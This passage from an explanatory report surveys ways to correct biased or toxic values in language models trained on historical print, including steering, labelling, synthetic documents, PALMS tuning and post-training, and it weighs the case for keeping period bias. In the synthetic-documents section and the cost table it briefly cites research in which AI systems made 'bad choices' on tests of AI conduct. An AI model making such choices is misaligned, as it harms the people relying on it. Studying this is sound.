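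### When toxic text makes correction easier

Removing harmful text may also make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with 1 billion parameters on the same amount of web text from C4. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training text. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

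They then tried to make the models less toxic by steering them. Steering finds how a model's internal activity differs between toxic and harmless text, and shifts that activity away from the toxic pattern as the model generates text. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about minority groups.

| Training text | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
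| C4 only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| C4 with 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic at first but much less toxic after steering. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with few toxic examples represents toxicity together with unrelated ideas, making it hard to change one without disturbing the others, and that more examples let the model represent toxicity separately. When 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, the benefit under steering began to shrink. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan.

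The benefit was much larger with direct preference optimisation than with supervised fine-tuning. With direct preference optimisation, the version with 10% 4chan data scored 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the version without 4chan. With supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 37.6 and 39.3.

This is a reason to test what a toxicity filter does before applying it to old print, but the result may not hold for old print. Insults on 4chan are easy to recognise, while a polite essay on why women should not vote looks much like other essays of its time. A model trained only on Victorian text may have no separate internal pattern for sexism, because few Victorian writers treated it as distinct.

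A less destructive alternative is to label text without changing it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes SafeLM, which marks harmful documents with a special token that developers can later use to steer the model away from that kind of writing. Li and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a sentence before each text said whether it was toxic. It cut the score on prompts about minority groups from 41.4 to 19.0, but on a second set of prompts only from 31.2 to 30.1. For old print, a label could give the year and what is known about the author, so that historians and developers could use the same corpus differently.

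### Synthetic documents

Developers can also have a modern model write the text that a corpus lacks. Tice and colleagues had several models generate nearly 15 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, for their experiment on how AI systems behave. Training on the documents about good choices sharply reduced the models' bad choices and lowered their average scores on tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Each full training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip.

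That experiment concerned one character, the AI assistant. Documents in which such an assistant supports equal treatment might have a similar effect on a model trained on old books, but nobody has published a test. If they did, they would change how the assistant answers without making the corpus more representative of the past. Synthetic essays in the voices of Victorian housemaids would be misleading as historical evidence, because a modern model would be guessing what the housemaids thought, and such models already exaggerate the piety of Victorian women.

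It is also unclear whether documents work better than example conversations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares the two for teaching compassion for animals. One model was trained on documents with 5.12 million relevant tokens, and the other on questions and answers with about 0.19 million. Any difference could therefore come from the amount of text as well as its form.

### Tuning on a few good answers

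The best-known small-scale method is PALMS, described in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. Solaiman and Dennison (2021) wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on eight sensitive topics, and a professional writer answered 80 questions in line with those positions. Only ten of the questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed weaknesses they had found in the model. The rest covered broad subjects like history and science. Each answer was 40 to 340 words long, so the whole set was under 30,000 words.

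They tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on these answers and tested them with 40 new questions, 34 of which had no close equivalent in the training set. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged the tuned models' answers closer to the intended positions. Toxicity scores also fell. Tuning on passages from books and Wikipedia lowered toxicity less, so good prose alone did not explain the improvement. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within 1 percentage point of its original score.

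This tuning may be less effective on models trained on old print, for two reasons. The improvement was greatest in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, while talkie has 13 billion. Solaiman and Dennison also suspect that tuning worked by drawing on similar opinions already in GPT-3's training text, and warn that it may work less well for cultures that rarely appear there. Victorian books contain some arguments for women's suffrage but almost nothing in favour of same-sex marriage. Tuning a model trained on them with eighty answers might bring out the first view but only teach the model to repeat the second.

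PALMS also does not settle whose positions the answers should express. Solaiman and Dennison based theirs on US law and international human rights law, and acknowledge that no single organisation should decide what is appropriate everywhere. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) adds that the writers' and raters' backgrounds matter, and that the human labour makes the process slow and expensive.

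Developers now use much larger sets of examples and several kinds of feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kinds they prefer. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Someone still has to choose the values that each method teaches.

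The first set of example answers a model is tuned on seems to matter most. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models through post-training and found that this stage, supervised fine-tuning, largely set their values. Tuning on widely used preference data then changed those values little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar ones. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer differ more, preference tuning could override the earlier values. A developer correcting a model trained on old print should therefore check which views its ordinary instruction examples express on contested subjects before adding a special set of examples.

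### Costs and evidence compared

The cheapest methods have some of the best evidence, but it all comes from models trained on modern text.

| Method | Main effect | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add period text by excluded groups | Reduces a selection effect | About $55,000 to $184,000 to transcribe the Black newspapers with leading commercial models, plus pretraining | No test of model values |
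| Add modern text | Reduces a period effect and ends the model's historical character | The text is free, but pretraining isn't | Indirect, from experiments with partisan and state news |
| Add warnings or rewrite | Weakens open hostility | Fast to classify, slower to rewrite | Arnett and colleagues trained no language model |
| Keep toxic text and steer | Reduces open hostility | Under 200 chip-hours for each small model | Toxicity of 16.3 instead of 36.3 with weak steering |
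| Add synthetic documents | Changes how one character behaves | About 20,000 chip-hours for a full run, less if added late | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9%, but on AI conduct only |
| Tune on a small set of answers | Changes direct answers | 80 written answers and a short tuning run | Better ratings on 40 questions, mostly in large models |
| Use large-scale post-training | Changes the assistant's behaviour | Often millions of examples | Strong for modern models, though effects of pretraining remain |

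The transcription cost is based on the $15 to $50 per million tokens that Cargnelutti and colleagues give for leading models. They avoided most of that expense by running a small OCR model on eight graphics chips. The small model recovered 11% more text than conventional software but could add words that were not in the original where the page was damaged.

Adding period text is the only method in the table that brings in what excluded people wrote or said at the time, but it also has the least evidence about its effect on a model's answers. Its value to historians doesn't depend on that evidence, since they can read the newspapers as well as train models on them.

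### The case for leaving the skew in

Many researchers build these models because they want to study the old judgements. Göttlich and colleagues tried to interfere as little as possible with the moral judgements Ranke-4B acquires in pretraining, an approach they call "uncontaminated bootstrapping". They expect the models to reproduce racism and misogyny, and consider this useful for studying how people expressed such views. Tuning the model to reject antisemitism would spoil it for a historian studying how newspapers of 1913 justified antisemitism.

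Other teams have made the same choice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model, intended for research, that keeps its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. Kocur released his Polish models with a warning about antisemitic statements. The makers of Ranke-4B plan to go further and give access only to researchers. Restricting access protects the public from the model's opinions without altering them, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

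The argument is convincing for period effects but much weaker for selection effects. A historian studying 1913 has good reason to keep the opinions of that year, but less reason to keep the proportions in which Harvard happened to collect them. Göttlich and colleagues report Ahmad's warning about archives shaped by colonial power, which applies even if nobody tampers with the text. Adding Black newspapers from before 1913 would give Ranke-4B a broader range of period opinion without adding hindsight.

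Some scholars would still want the unaltered version, for instance to study what one library preserved. Developers can release both versions, as long as they record what they added.

Even when tuning keeps modern opinion out, developers must choose whose words the model learns from. Luo and colleagues assembled 30 examples of longer conversations for TypewriterLM from sources published before 1914. Fifteen came from catechisms and from literary dialogues by writers such as Dickens. The other fifteen taught the model to answer with the exact words of members of parliament who spoke between 1853 and 1864, when women could not sit in the House of Commons and most working men could not vote.
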